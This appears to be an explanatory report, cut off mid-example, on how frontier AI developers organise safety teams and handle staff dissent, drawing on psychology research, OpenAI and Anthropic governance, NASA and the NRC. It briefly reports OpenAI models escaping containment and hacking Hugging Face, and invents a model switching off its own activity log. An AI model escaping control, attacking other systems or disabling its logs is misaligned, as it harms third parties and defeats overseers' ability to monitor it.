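# How AI developers supervise their safety teams and hear their concerns

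## What safety staff do and why their concerns can fail to reach the top

Frontier AI developers are the few companies that build the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. Their safety staff are the people, in any department, whose job is to assess or reduce the risks of the company's AI systems. Some test new models before release, for example to see whether a model can break into a computer network or help someone make a biological weapon. Some turn the results into a written risk assessment. Others build safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests and monitors that track what a model does with its tools. Before a launch, safety staff advise the managers who decide whether to release the model and with what restrictions, but they usually have no authority to make that decision themselves.

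Safety staff see things that directors and regulators cannot, mainly because a model exists inside the company before anyone outside can use it. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that a catastrophic risk could emerge in that period. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources to describe alarm among staff at both companies. Nobody can judge whether the staff are right without access to the models.

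Directors and regulators also tend to see finished documents, which can hide how the work went. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people who speak up from inside AI companies, has collected press accounts based on anonymous insiders. According to one from April 2025, OpenAI cut safety testing of its flagship models from months to days and tested earlier versions than the ones it released. AIWI did not ask the companies to confirm any of these accounts. If this account is right, only the people who ran the tests would have known, because a passing result doesn't show how long the testing took.

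### Four kinds of concern

A safety concern is a good-faith belief that a system, decision or process could cause serious harm, whether or not anyone broke a rule. Concerns differ in who should hear them and what evidence would prove them. The four examples here are invented.

Some concerns are about technical risks. For example, a tester gives a new model control of a computer and finds that in 6 of 200 runs the model switched off its own activity log. No one has done anything wrong, but the cause is unknown. The tester needs to report this to someone who understands the result and has the authority to delay the release. The evidence is the logs, a colleague's repeat of the runs and a statement of what remains unknown. The person who receives the report may never be certain, so they have to decide based on probability.

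A breach of a published commitment is easier to prove. Suppose a company has promised to finish testing a model for biological-weapons risks before its own staff start using it, and an engineer notices that the research department had been using it for two weeks when the tests began. The engineer can prove the breach with the text of the promise and the dates when use and testing began. The complaint should go to whoever is responsible for the commitment and can correct the public record. A technical manager might reply that the model turned out to be harmless, which may be true but does not change the fact that the company broke its promise.

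Misconduct is a person's breach of law or company policy, which is different from a disputed judgement about risk. For example, a team leader might delete two bad results from a risk assessment and tell its author to keep quiet. A concern like this should go to an investigator outside the leader's reporting line, the chain of managers who set a person's work, pay and promotion. Because someone's career depends on the finding, the investigator will want the earlier drafts, the messages and the leader's own explanation.

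The hardest case is a failing of senior leadership. Suppose that over a year a chief executive sets four launch dates before the risk assessments have begun, and each time tells the board that the safety staff are content. Any one of these decisions might be defensible. Only the pattern proves the failing, and to find it someone must compare what staff wrote with what directors heard. Only independent directors or an outside body can do that, because everyone else at the company works for the chief executive. Yet according to AIWI's *Call on AI Companies*, it is "not uncommon" for reports to go straight to the executives or managers they are about.

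Real events mix these kinds, and the person who notices the first sign often cannot tell which kind it is. The law has also treated them differently. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that California's general whistleblower statute protects workers who report a violation of law, but not those who disclose a serious public danger that breaks no law. California widened the protection in 2025 with SB 53, its law on frontier AI. Still, of the four kinds, technical risk has had the weakest legal protection for those who report it, even though it is the reason developers employ safety staff.

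### Anonymous and confidential

Staff often ask for anonymity and are offered confidentiality. A report is anonymous if nobody can tell who made it, and confidential if someone can tell but has promised not to disclose it. A court order, a careless email or a new manager can undo that promise. Anonymity depends instead on what the system records and how many people could have written the message.

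AIWI's survey of staff at six developers illustrates the effort needed to protect respondents' anonymity. AIWI logs no internet addresses, stores contact details separately from the answers, lets people skip any question (including the name of their employer) and discourages them from using work devices. But it also has to keep impostors out, so it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey, which is hard to reconcile with its promise to collect no metadata.

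Anonymity can also fail later. In one case that AIWI lists for February 2026, OpenAI's security team built a special version of ChatGPT, with access to staff messages, email and documents, to work out which employees had seen leaked information. People who report technical risks often can't be anonymous even at the start. If only three people ran the test on the activity log, a report with enough detail to be useful shows that it came from one of them. Without that detail, the recipient has nothing to check and can't ask for more unless the channel allows replies.

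### How bad news gets lost

Psychologists call the reluctance to pass on bad news the mum effect. *Media Selection for the Delivery of Good and Bad News* (Head, Griffin and Bateman, 1984) describes an experiment on it that Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser ran in 1970. While a participant worked on a dummy task, an experimenter came in and announced that an absent participant should call home, for good news in some sessions and bad news in others. Soon afterwards an actor playing the absent person walked in. Of the 36 people tested, 35 mentioned that there was a message. When the news was good, 82 per cent also said so, but when it was bad only 26 per cent did, even after the actor had asked whether they knew anything more.

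In a 1972 study by Tesser, Rosen and a colleague, only half of the participants told the person concerned that the news was bad, but 85 per cent told a bystander what kind of news had come. Staff at AI companies may similarly share concerns with one another more readily than with their leaders. When the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly quit Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about the technology, a colleague wrote in a staff group chat, "It's what we've all been saying," according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026).

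People may be reluctant to pass on bad news even when it matters. *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* (1979) describes a field experiment in which researchers "lost" postcards on public transport in five European cities. In every city except Madrid, finders returned fewer of the cards with unfavourable messages, but only if the message was important.

In a company, the news also passes through several people. The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect* summarises 1986 work by Janet Fulk and Sirish Mani, who identified four ways subordinates distort what they send upwards: they pass on only part of what they receive, stress some points in summary and shorten others, hold back useful information, or actively change it. The invented tester's finding could be lost this way with little dishonesty. She writes that the model switched off its log in 6 of 200 runs, for unknown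 reasons. Her team leader reports a rare logging fault under investigation. The vice-president tells the chief executive that there are no blocking issues. Each statement is a fair summary of the one before, but the last no longer contains the warning.

Fulk and Mani also surveyed more than 300 employees of a public utility. Those who trusted their supervisor distorted information less, and those who were unsure of their role distorted it more. The second finding suggests that employers could easily reduce distortion by writing the duty to pass on bad news into the job. Head and colleagues offer some support for this. They told students playing middle managers to relay budget decisions to their subordinates, and the students chose to deliver refusals face to face more often than by memo or telephone. But the students were sending news down the hierarchy, and they could not choose to keep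 quiet.

Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken, management scholars at New York University, moved the question from individuals to whole organisations in 2000. *Sounds of Silence*, a short version of that work, starts with managers, who feel threatened by criticism from below, find it less credible than criticism from above, and often take agreement as a sign that the organisation is healthy. Staff notice this and share their impressions, sometimes on thin evidence. For example, when someone objects to a plan and later misses a promotion, colleagues tell each other that the objection was the cause. In time the group comes to believe that speaking up is dangerous or useless. Top managers hear no objections and conclude that everyone agrees. This is a theory and not a measurement, but a board should know about it if it is reassured by a quiet safety team.

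For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 full-time employees from consulting, finance, pharmaceuticals, advertising and other industries, recruited from part-time MBA classes at a large urban university. Thirty-four of them (85 per cent) had at least once felt unable to raise an issue with a superior although they thought it important. About half said they were generally comfortable speaking up. People most often avoided raising the competence or performance of a colleague or boss (37.5 per cent), so concerns about leadership may be especially likely to go unreported. Of the 34, 26 believed that co-workers knew of the same problem and were just as uneasy about raising it.

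The sample was small and young, and the interviewees volunteered and relied on memory, so the 85 per cent figure cannot be assumed to apply to AI companies. The reasons people gave are more useful than the rate.

### Fear and futility

Interviewees could name several reasons. Milliken and colleagues counted these beliefs about what would happen if they spoke:

| Expected result of speaking up | Share of the 40 interviewees |
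|---|---|
| Others would see them as a troublemaker or complainer | 30% |
| It would damage a relationship | 27.5% |
| It would make no difference | 25% |
| They would lose their job, miss promotion or suffer other punishment | 22.5% |
| It would upset or harm someone else | 20% |

Retaliation, meaning harmful treatment of someone for raising a concern, ranks only fourth. A policy that forbids managers from dismissing people for speaking up is necessary, but it does not address the two most common fears. One AI company insider similarly told AIWI that they expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination" from using official channels.

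Some employees stay silent because they believe nothing will change, which is a separate problem from fear. An employee who is afraid needs protection, a recipient outside the reporting line and perhaps anonymity, but one who expects no result needs a named person who must reply by a set date with a decision and the reasons for it. Protection does nothing to change that expectation, and getting no reply from an anonymous inbox will confirm it. Safety staff may be especially prone to this belief, since they advise and others decide. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* describes three studies in which Morrison and two co-authors found that a sense of powerlessness plays a key part in silence.

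Both obstacles also affected people who did speak up. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examined 30 well-known whistleblowers from 15 industries, in cases from 1978 to 2020. Fear of retaliation, social pressure and doubt that anyone would act on the report each affected 40 to 80 per cent of them. Half made their first report to someone outside the organisation, and more than 80 per cent made their last report to someone outside, which suggests that people take their concerns elsewhere when internal reporting fails. The sample excludes people who stayed silent and favours famous cases, so it cannot show how common either obstacle is.

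### What differs at an AI developer

None of this research comes from AI companies, and several features of these companies probably make the problem worse. The most obvious is money. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and declined to sign an agreement not to criticise it, he put about $2 million of vested equity at risk. AIWI says this was 85 per cent of his family's net worth at the time. In September 2026 The Irish Times reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic planned to list their shares within a year. This gives an employee with doubts a reason to wait before raising them, and the manager who hears them may well own shares too.

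A tester who is worried about an unreleased model cannot ask a friend at another firm for a second opinion, as an engineer worried about a bridge could, because the work is secret. Executives have a legitimate interest in that secrecy. The job market is also small. AIWI's survey of the frontier covers only six employers, so a reputation as a troublemaker may follow a specialist to most of the places he could work next.

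Many safety staff joined because they take the dangers of AI seriously, and so did some of their managers. This shared mission should help, but it also means that staff who object are objecting to a friend who believes he is doing the right thing. Dibble (2017), in *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, asked students to imagine that they knew a close friend's exam result. Fear of distressing the friend predicted their reluctance to tell the friend far better than fear of blame did. An imagined exam result is very different from a model launch, but one in five interviewees in the 2003 study also worried about harming someone else.

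Finally, many disputes at an AI developer have no rule to settle them. No regulation specifies whether 6 runs in 200 is too many. Iskander Haykel, a policy analyst at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Transformer that even a law protecting disclosures about public health might not clearly cover dangers such as AI persuasion. A manager can therefore overrule a tester in good faith, but unless he explains his decision, she cannot tell whether he considered her concern or ignored it.

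People at these companies do speak up about AI risk. Six employees told The Irish Times that some AI workers were urging top executives to pause development, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have called for a slower pace. But while general alarm is safe to voice when the chief executive shares it, a specific objection to next month's launch is not, and it may still go unheard amid the general discussion of risk.

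These obstacles determine the order of the work. A company should first decide who manages its safety staff, because a manager responsible for the launch date should not also set their pay. Next, staff need a routine way to disagree openly and to go above their manager, since technical disputes belong in ordinary meetings. A formal reporting channel is for concerns those meetings cannot handle. The law sets minimum terms for this channel, and the people who run it must be able to tell retaliation from legitimate discipline. The company can then use surveys and counts of reports to check whether these arrangements work, but it must deal with staff who do not answer, staff who answer guardedly, and teams so small that a percentage identifies someone. Finally, the board needs its own view of management, and outside reviewers to test that view, because nobody else can act when the failure is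 at the top.

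## Deciding who manages safety staff

Whoever manages safety staff sets their goals, such as whether they spend the month on a new test or on preparing a launch. The manager also decides their pay and promotion, and allots their computing power, which they need because a single study may require running a large model thousands of times. The manager also decides whether they can publish their work, and outsiders cannot check it unless they do. Who makes these decisions matters more than the department's name, and a company can divide them among several people.

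Developers can choose among four arrangements or combine them. The usual division of powers is as follows, though companies vary.

| Arrangement | Goals and pay | Computing budget | Permission to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff inside research or product teams | Head of research or product | The same person, from the pool that also trains models | The same person, often with the legal department |
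| Separate safety department | An executive for safety, who answers to the chief executive | The chief executive divides it between departments | The safety executive, unless the chief executive objects |
| Risk function that checks the builders | A chief risk officer, ideally with direct access to the board | Small, so it often relies on the builders to run tests | It seldom publishes, and reports to executives and directors |
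| Internal audit | A head of audit, whose own pay and dismissal need the board's approval | The board approves it | The board decides |

Safety staff who work inside a research team learn about plans for a model early. A tester who sits with the people training a model might hear in March that the model will control a web browser, while there is still time to ask for changes during training. In a separate department, she might not hear until May, three weeks before the launch. But her manager in the research team is also responsible for the launch. He can delay her safety work without suppressing anything, by putting her on a product problem for a month or telling her that her experiment must wait because the training run needs the chips. Either decision will look reasonable to everyone, including him.

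A separate department gives safety staff an executive who can argue with the head of research as an equal, and careers that do not depend on launch dates. But the department tends to get information late, and the teams building the models may come to treat it as an obstacle. A company can also close one department more easily than it can remove safety staff spread across many teams.

Staff in a risk function check the builders' work but build no safeguards themselves. They can question whether 200 runs of a test were enough without defending their own design. However, they depend on the builders for access and explanations, and if they cannot run the model themselves, they may end up checking only that a form is complete.

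Internal auditors examine whether the company's procedures work, and report to the board, usually through its audit committee. They would rarely test a model, but if a chief executive misled the board about his safety staff, they could compare the staff's drafts with the papers the directors received. He could not cut the auditors' pay for doing so without the board's agreement. However, auditors work slowly and mostly after the event, so they might find a pattern of misleading reports over a year but would not stop a launch that was days away.

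### Three lines of defence and the case for internal audit

Banks and other large companies often combine these arrangements in a system called the three lines of defence. The people who build and run a product are responsible for its risks from day to day. A risk team sets limits, advises the builders and challenges their judgement. Internal auditors check both groups and tell the board what they find. The Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body, revised the system in 2020 and renamed it the Three Lines Model.

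*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), by the AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett, describes how AI companies could adopt it. In the invented example of the tester's finding about the activity log, the research team would look for the cause and try to fix it. The risk function would decide whether the fix was good enough, and could ask for another 200 runs. Some months later, the auditors would check whether the people who approved the launch had received the result, and how it was worded.

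Schuett then argued specifically for auditors in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023). Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly and escape notice, it is hard to stop a released model from causing harm, and even experts find the risks difficult to assess. Developers also did not seem to follow other industries' best practices for governing risk. Auditors who answer to the board could find procedures that do not work, give directors a more accurate picture and act as a contact for whistleblowers. Schuett accepts that auditors might not be enough, but considers them an obvious first step because other industries already use them.

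The banks' experience is a reason to doubt the three lines model. Many British banks adopted it with their regulators' encouragement, and it did not prevent the failures that the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards later investigated. In *Changing banking for good* (2013), the commission concluded that the model had created a misplaced sense of security and blurred responsibilities, and that staff in risk, compliance and audit lacked the status to challenge the people who ran the business.

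An AI developer could easily repeat this. People who can judge whether a capability test was any good are scarce, and the research department can offer them more interesting work. An auditor without that knowledge can confirm that a test took place before the launch, but not that it was the right test. Auditors are also employees and may own shares in the company. An annual audit plan suits a bank better than a company that releases a new model every few weeks.

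These are good reasons not to rely on internal audit alone, but it is still worth having because it gives the chief executive less control over the people doing the checking than the other arrangements do. The evidence for the whole system comes from other industries, so a developer that adopts it should check whether it works.

### OpenAI's reorganisations

OpenAI has the best-documented record of any developer, because it has reorganised often and many of its former staff have spoken publicly. In July 2023 it announced the Superalignment team to find ways to control AI systems more intelligent than people. OpenAI promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Press accounts often shorten this to 20 per cent of the company's computing power, which would have been a much larger promise as the company grew.

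The team lasted ten months. In May 2024 its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, and OpenAI said it was closing the team and moving its members into its wider research effort. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, Leike complained that the team had been "struggling for compute". Obsolete, a newsletter on AI and capitalism, cites a Fortune report that the team never got the computing power it was promised. OpenAI had made that promise publicly without setting yearly amounts or naming anyone to enforce it.

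Miles Brundage resigned in October 2024 as OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. OpenAI disbanded his AGI Readiness team and moved its members to other departments. Brundage said that limits on what he could publish were one reason he left. Such limits also weaken researchers inside the company, because those without published work have less outside reputation to rely on in an argument with a manager.

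OpenAI made other changes quietly. In July 2024 it moved Aleksander Mądry from leading the Preparedness team, which tracked catastrophic risks, to working on AI reasoning. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down in spring 2025 to become what he called an intern on a healthcare team. A spokesperson told Obsolete that OpenAI had distributed preparedness work across several teams and put all safety governance under its Safety Advisory Group, the internal group that reviews risk assessments. In February 2026 OpenAI refilled the post of Head of Preparedness by hiring Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*.

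That month also brought news that OpenAI had disbanded its Mission Alignment team and transferred its seven employees. This closure probably matters less than the others. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* explains that OpenAI created the team in 2024 to promote the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone, which is a different job from technical safety research. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* nevertheless calls the team Superalignment's successor.

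The largest change came at OpenAI in July 2026. Johannes Heidecke, who had led the Safety Systems department since 2024, announced that he was leaving. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, in her new role as vice-president of research and safety. The Next Web counted this as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead.

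So Glaese now leads safety at OpenAI. Saachi Jain runs Safety Systems under her as interim head, and as of early October the press had not reported a permanent successor to Heidecke. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* noted in July that the company still had a Head of Preparedness. The head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left in August. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit*, she was reportedly the company's only dedicated ethicist.

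OpenAI's Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams both closed when their leaders left, so staff who join such a team have reason to doubt that it will outlast the person who hired them. These departures and closures do not prove that OpenAI does less safety work than it did in 2023, because people leave for many reasons and an organisation chart does not show how many tests a company runs.

### The dispute over integration

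Chen defended the merger in a memo quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). He wrote that OpenAI was training models much faster and that release cycles had shortened, which made safety work harder to coordinate. He wanted safety staff to have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches. Critics reply that a safety team inside research has less independence and less power to delay or block a product.

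Chen and his critics can both be right, because he is concerned with how early safety staff learn about a model, while they are concerned with whether safety staff can stop its launch. A company could satisfy both by keeping testers alongside the people who build the models and giving someone outside research the authority to refuse a launch and the final say on the testers' pay. OpenAI has not published any such division of powers for the merged department.

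A partial test came in August 2026, when OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. Its models had broken into Hugging Face, and it had found that its unreleased model Astra might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Glaese as saying that staff could not proceed until their training runs met the new requirements, however long that took. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put the overhead of the new monitoring at about 20 per cent of computing power.

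So an executive in charge of both research and safety did hold up research, even though this was a considerable sacrifice. But the break-in was already public, and probably few people at the company wanted to argue for carrying on as before. A harder test would be whether to delay research over an ambiguous result that nobody outside the company knew about. Glaese would have to weigh research against safety herself, with no equally senior safety executive to object.

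David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, thinks the problem goes beyond organizational structure. He quit and wrote in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026 that the company's culture was broken. He blames extreme confidence and constant sprints, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. The article says he wants AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants, with several layers of safeguards so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. OpenAI responded that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. An independent reporting line could be one of the layers Robinson wants, but it would not by itself give anyone more time before a launch.

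### What the RSO and the SAG may decide

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) is the executive in charge of carrying out its rules on catastrophic risk. Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July, the RSO also approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models. The RSO reviews major contracts, interprets the policy when its meaning is unclear, receives reports of breaches, and monitors whether the work has enough resources.

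Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on the dangers of its models every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer together decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for the company's plans. They must then send the report, their decision and staff feedback on the draft to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in the company that elects board members. This lets directors read objections that the two executives rejected.

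The chief executive and the RSO can propose changes to the policy, but the board must approve them in consultation with the LTBT. The board and the LTBT must also approve a Risk Report when the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the danger other companies' models already create.

The policy has no rule for what happens if the chief executive and the RSO disagree. It does not specify who appoints the RSO, sets their pay or can remove them, and it does not require them to be independent of research. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was also its chief science officer. He is probably senior enough that anyone in the company would listen to him, but he is also checking work that he helps to direct.

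OpenAI's SAG, by contrast, only advises. The April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* describes it as a group of leaders from across the company. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the SAG reviews whether safeguards are sufficient and can recommend approving a release, testing further or strengthening the safeguards. Management can accept or reject the advice, and the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees those decisions.

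The SAG may have more influence in practice. In April 2025 a spokesperson told Obsolete that the SAG's chair, Sandhini Agarwal, was in charge of all judgements about which safeguards were necessary. But the leadership rotates every year, and under the original 2023 rules the chief executive appointed the members for one-year terms, according to *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*. Short terms bring in fresh views, and they also let whoever makes the appointments drop a critic without dismissing anyone.

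These rules may change soon. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Anyone assessing the new version should first check whether the SAG still only makes recommendations. They should also read OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. It partly overlaps with the Preparedness Framework.

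The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has internal councils, including the AGI Safety Council, review plans for handling dangerous capabilities. Under Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025), a leadership team decides whether to release a model after researchers, product staff and other specialists have reviewed the remaining risk. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) makes "risk owners" responsible for reducing particular risks. These 2025 documents do not set out who decides the pay or computing budget of safety staff, so a board member or assessor would have to ask the companies.

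### NASA's technical authority

NASA tried to solve the same problem after two fatal accidents. In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam struck the wing of the space shuttle Columbia during launch. Engineers asked for images of the wing in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. The shuttle broke up on its return and all seven astronauts died.

In its report that August, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the safety staff depended for their funding on the programmes they were supposed to check. NASA had set up a safety office at headquarters after the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, but the office had no direct authority over the shuttle programme's safety staff. The board recommended an independent technical authority that would own the technical requirements and decide every request to waive one. Headquarters would fund the authority, which would have no responsibility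 for schedule or cost.

NASA first gave this authority to selected engineers under its chief engineer, and within a few years moved much of it to the engineering departments of its centres, closer to the work. It now has separate technical authorities for engineering, safety, and health and medical. A project manager who wants a waiver needs the agreement of the relevant authority, whose job is not funded by the project. If the two disagree, each can take the dispute up their own chain of managers, as far as the head of the agency.

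An AI developer could copy this arrangement almost directly. Suppose its rules require a complete set of biological-weapons tests before launch, and a product manager wants to launch with one test unfinished. The manager would have to request a waiver from a specialist whose pay and budget come from outside research and product. That specialist could work beside the testers every day, which would address Chen's concern about late information. The SAG cannot block a waiver, since management can reject its advice. The RSO's approval is closer to this arrangement, but the published policy does not require that the RSO be funded separately or have no responsibility for research.

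The comparison has limits. NASA has thousands of written engineering requirements, while AI developers are still working out what to require, and the power to refuse a waiver does little if the rules are vague. NASA also has no investors or rivals about to release a similar product. The shuttle's 22 flights after Columbia, all without losing a crew, are too few to prove much, and NASA had changed many other things as well.

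### Questions that expose a weak structure

You can answer few of these questions from an organisation chart. It helps to ask for recent examples and documents, and to put the same questions separately to the head of safety and to someone two levels below.

- Who can cut the team's budget, staff or computing power after an unwelcome finding? Does anyone outside that person's chain of command have to agree first?
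- Who decided the last pay rise of the person who wrote the most critical risk assessment of the past year, and was that manager also responsible for the launch date?
- How much computing power did the safety team ask for last quarter, how much did it get, and who refused the rest? If the company has promised a share, what is it a share of, and by when?
- When did a safety objection last delay a launch, and for how long? If nobody can remember one, ask to see the objections that management overruled.
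- What happens if the head of safety and the chief executive disagree the night before a release?
- Who can stop a safety researcher from publishing, and does that person have to give reasons in writing?
- Do the people who designed a safeguard also decide whether it is good enough?
- Who can dismiss the head of safety, and would the board hear that person's own account before the announcement?
- Can an ordinary member of the safety staff say what the company has promised and who is responsible for doing it? One former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that they could never really tell.

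## Disagreeing openly and going above a manager

An employee and her manager should resolve most disagreements about risk by talking. When they don't, she needs a way to contest the decision under her own name, without accusing anyone of misconduct and before anyone opens a formal case.

The simplest way for a safety team member to disagree openly is to write down what she disagrees with and why, and have the company attach her dissent, unedited, to the risk assessment. The people who approve the launch then read her own words, so managers can't soften her warning as they pass it along. Anthropic does part of this by sending its board the staff feedback on draft Risk Reports.

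A safety team member who disagrees with her manager should be able to meet her manager's manager. It helps if he meets each person on the team about once a month, because then nobody has to explain why she asked for a meeting. If the meeting doesn't resolve the disagreement, she should have the right to speak to the person or committee that makes the decision, because otherwise her manager has to present an argument he has already rejected.

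Finally, a named person should have to give her a written reply with reasons by a set date, and always before the launch. Without a deadline, the company can delay its reply until the model is out. None of this lets her block a launch, so the company still needs someone with the authority to refuse one. It also doesn't help people who are afraid to give their names, so the company needs an anonymous channel for them.

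### Leaders above the direct manager

Detert and Treviño (2010), in *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups*, found that leaders at many levels, from supervisors to senior managers, affected how employees felt about speaking up, both directly and indirectly. They interviewed 89 employees in two manufacturing units and two research units of a high-tech multinational, chosen because the units had given very different answers to questions about speaking up in a company-wide survey. According to Psych Safety's summary of the study, also titled *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups*, earlier work had concentrated on the immediate supervisor and on distant top management. Detert and Treviño drew attention to "skip-level" leaders, who are two to five levels above the employee.

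So a friendly team leader may not be enough if the vice-president above him has a reputation for punishing delay. But the study covers one company and did not test whether meetings with senior managers make people more willing to object. Many people stay silent because they expect nothing to change, so a vice-president who holds such meetings should at least tell staff afterwards what he did about their objections.

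### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's procedure

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear plants, has had a formal procedure for dissent for more than 30 years. An employee who disagrees with an established position of the agency can file a differing professional opinion. A directive from the NRC (2023) sets out the steps:

1. The employee first discusses the problem with her supervisor or with the managers responsible for the position, unless circumstances prevent it.
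2. She fills in a form that states the agency's position, her own view, what could happen if the agency rejects it, and possible alternatives. She rates the urgency, safety significance and complexity of the issue as high, medium or low, and can suggest people to review it.
3. A programme manager decides within 10 business days whether the procedure covers the issue. He may spend about 10 more trying to settle it informally.
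4. The agency appoints a panel, normally of three people, including one from her list if she gave one. The chair can never be her supervisor or her supervisor's boss. As far as possible, the panel excludes anyone who worked on the disputed position.
5. The panel agrees a summary of the issues with her, investigates and reports within 75 business days. It should ignore her motives and qualifications.
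6. The head of the office that produced the disputed document, or a deputy, decides within 30 business days and gives her written reasons. The panel's advice does not bind him.
7. She has 15 business days to appeal to the agency's executive director, or to the commissioners if her office reports to them. They aim to decide within 60 business days of receiving the file, and their decision is final.
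8. The agency keeps the file for 30 years and posts closed cases on an internal website. She can ask managers to consider publishing hers.

The employee can prepare her case during working hours, but she must still do any work that follows from a decision she opposes.

The sixth step is the weakest, because the person who decides runs the office whose work she is disputing. Her protections are the panel's written report, which he has to answer, and the appeal. The procedure is also much too slow for an AI launch. The NRC aims to decide within 135 business days, or about six months, and to finish an appeal in another 77. Managers can act sooner if a danger seems immediate.

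An AI developer would do better to start from the NRC's other procedure, called non-concurrence. According to an NRC poster, it applies while a document is still a draft, so an employee who declines to agree to the draft can have her objection considered before the decision. But this procedure also has a gap. Harrison (2018) notes in *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, an internal NRC review, that a manager with a "compelling reason" can sign the document before anyone has finished evaluating the objection. Managers at an AI company would soon use this exception to meet launch dates.

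### How much staff use and trust it

Few people file differing professional opinions. The NRC (2014) counted 28 in about ten years, although it makes hundreds if not thousands of decisions each year. It surveyed the 12 people who had filed one and still worked there, and nine replied. All nine said management had heard their views, eight said they had been treated fairly, and seven said the process had improved the final decision. Six had received an award. These are good results, but the survey left out anyone who had quit.

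Results were much worse in a survey of staff who had filed formal objections. According to Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014), three-quarters of respondents reported poor performance reviews afterwards and 63 per cent felt excluded from work activities. Only 32 per cent thought the agency had fully considered their views before deciding. The respondents had probably used the non-concurrence procedure, which may partly explain the difference.

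It is hard to tell how much of this was retaliation. The NRC's inspector general looked into complaints about non-concurrence in 2010 and confirmed that several people had received lower ratings straight after objecting, but he could not show that the objections were the cause. A study of reprisals that the agency released with its *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018) describes his findings. It also found only about five reports of reprisal in three years, and suggested that employees might not report it because they expected to be disbelieved or punished further.

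The same study includes surveys of the whole staff. The share who thought it was safe to speak up at the NRC rose from 45 per cent in 1998 to 77 per cent in 2015, though most of the improvement came before 2009. In 2015, about 62 per cent were willing to use one of the two procedures and 15 per cent were unwilling, 82 per cent of whom feared negative consequences. About a third of all employees believed that using the procedures harmed careers, and half did not know whether it did.

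Dave Lochbaum, then at the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group often critical of the NRC, took a harsher view. In *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (2018), he argued that the agency would not tolerate such figures at a nuclear plant. He also wrote that in every year but one since 1996, more NRC employees had contacted him than workers from all nuclear plants combined. His count is informal, but it suggests that a detailed internal procedure does not stop people from taking their concerns outside.

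Harrison's review collected more than 400 complaints about the two procedures. People who had filed objections mostly doubted that the procedures worked, while the managers who decided the cases mostly complained that the procedures were inefficient. Harrison called this the project's biggest challenge. He recommended smaller panels for simple issues and an ombudsman, a neutral person who helps both sides settle a dispute. He also noted that the US Food and Drug Administration got better survey results after it made differing opinions much more visible to staff.

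The 2023 directive adopted the smaller panels and added the attempt at an early settlement. But at a June 2025 workshop described by the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), former commissioners, managers and staff were still discussing how to improve the procedures.

The NRC's experience suggests that an AI developer should adopt its practices of requiring written reasons and keeping a permanent file, but finish the process in days rather than months. The developer should also have someone outside the reporting line check each dissenter's next performance review, because many NRC employees still expect reprisals even though the agency has forbidden them for years.

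### A test cut short before a launch

Suppose a company's rules say that it will not release a model that can break into a test network in 1 per cent of attempts or more. An evaluator plans 300 attempts. The company then brings the launch forward, and her manager stops the test after 100, none of which succeeded. The draft risk assessment says that the model is below the limit. On the Friday before a Thursday launch, she writes:

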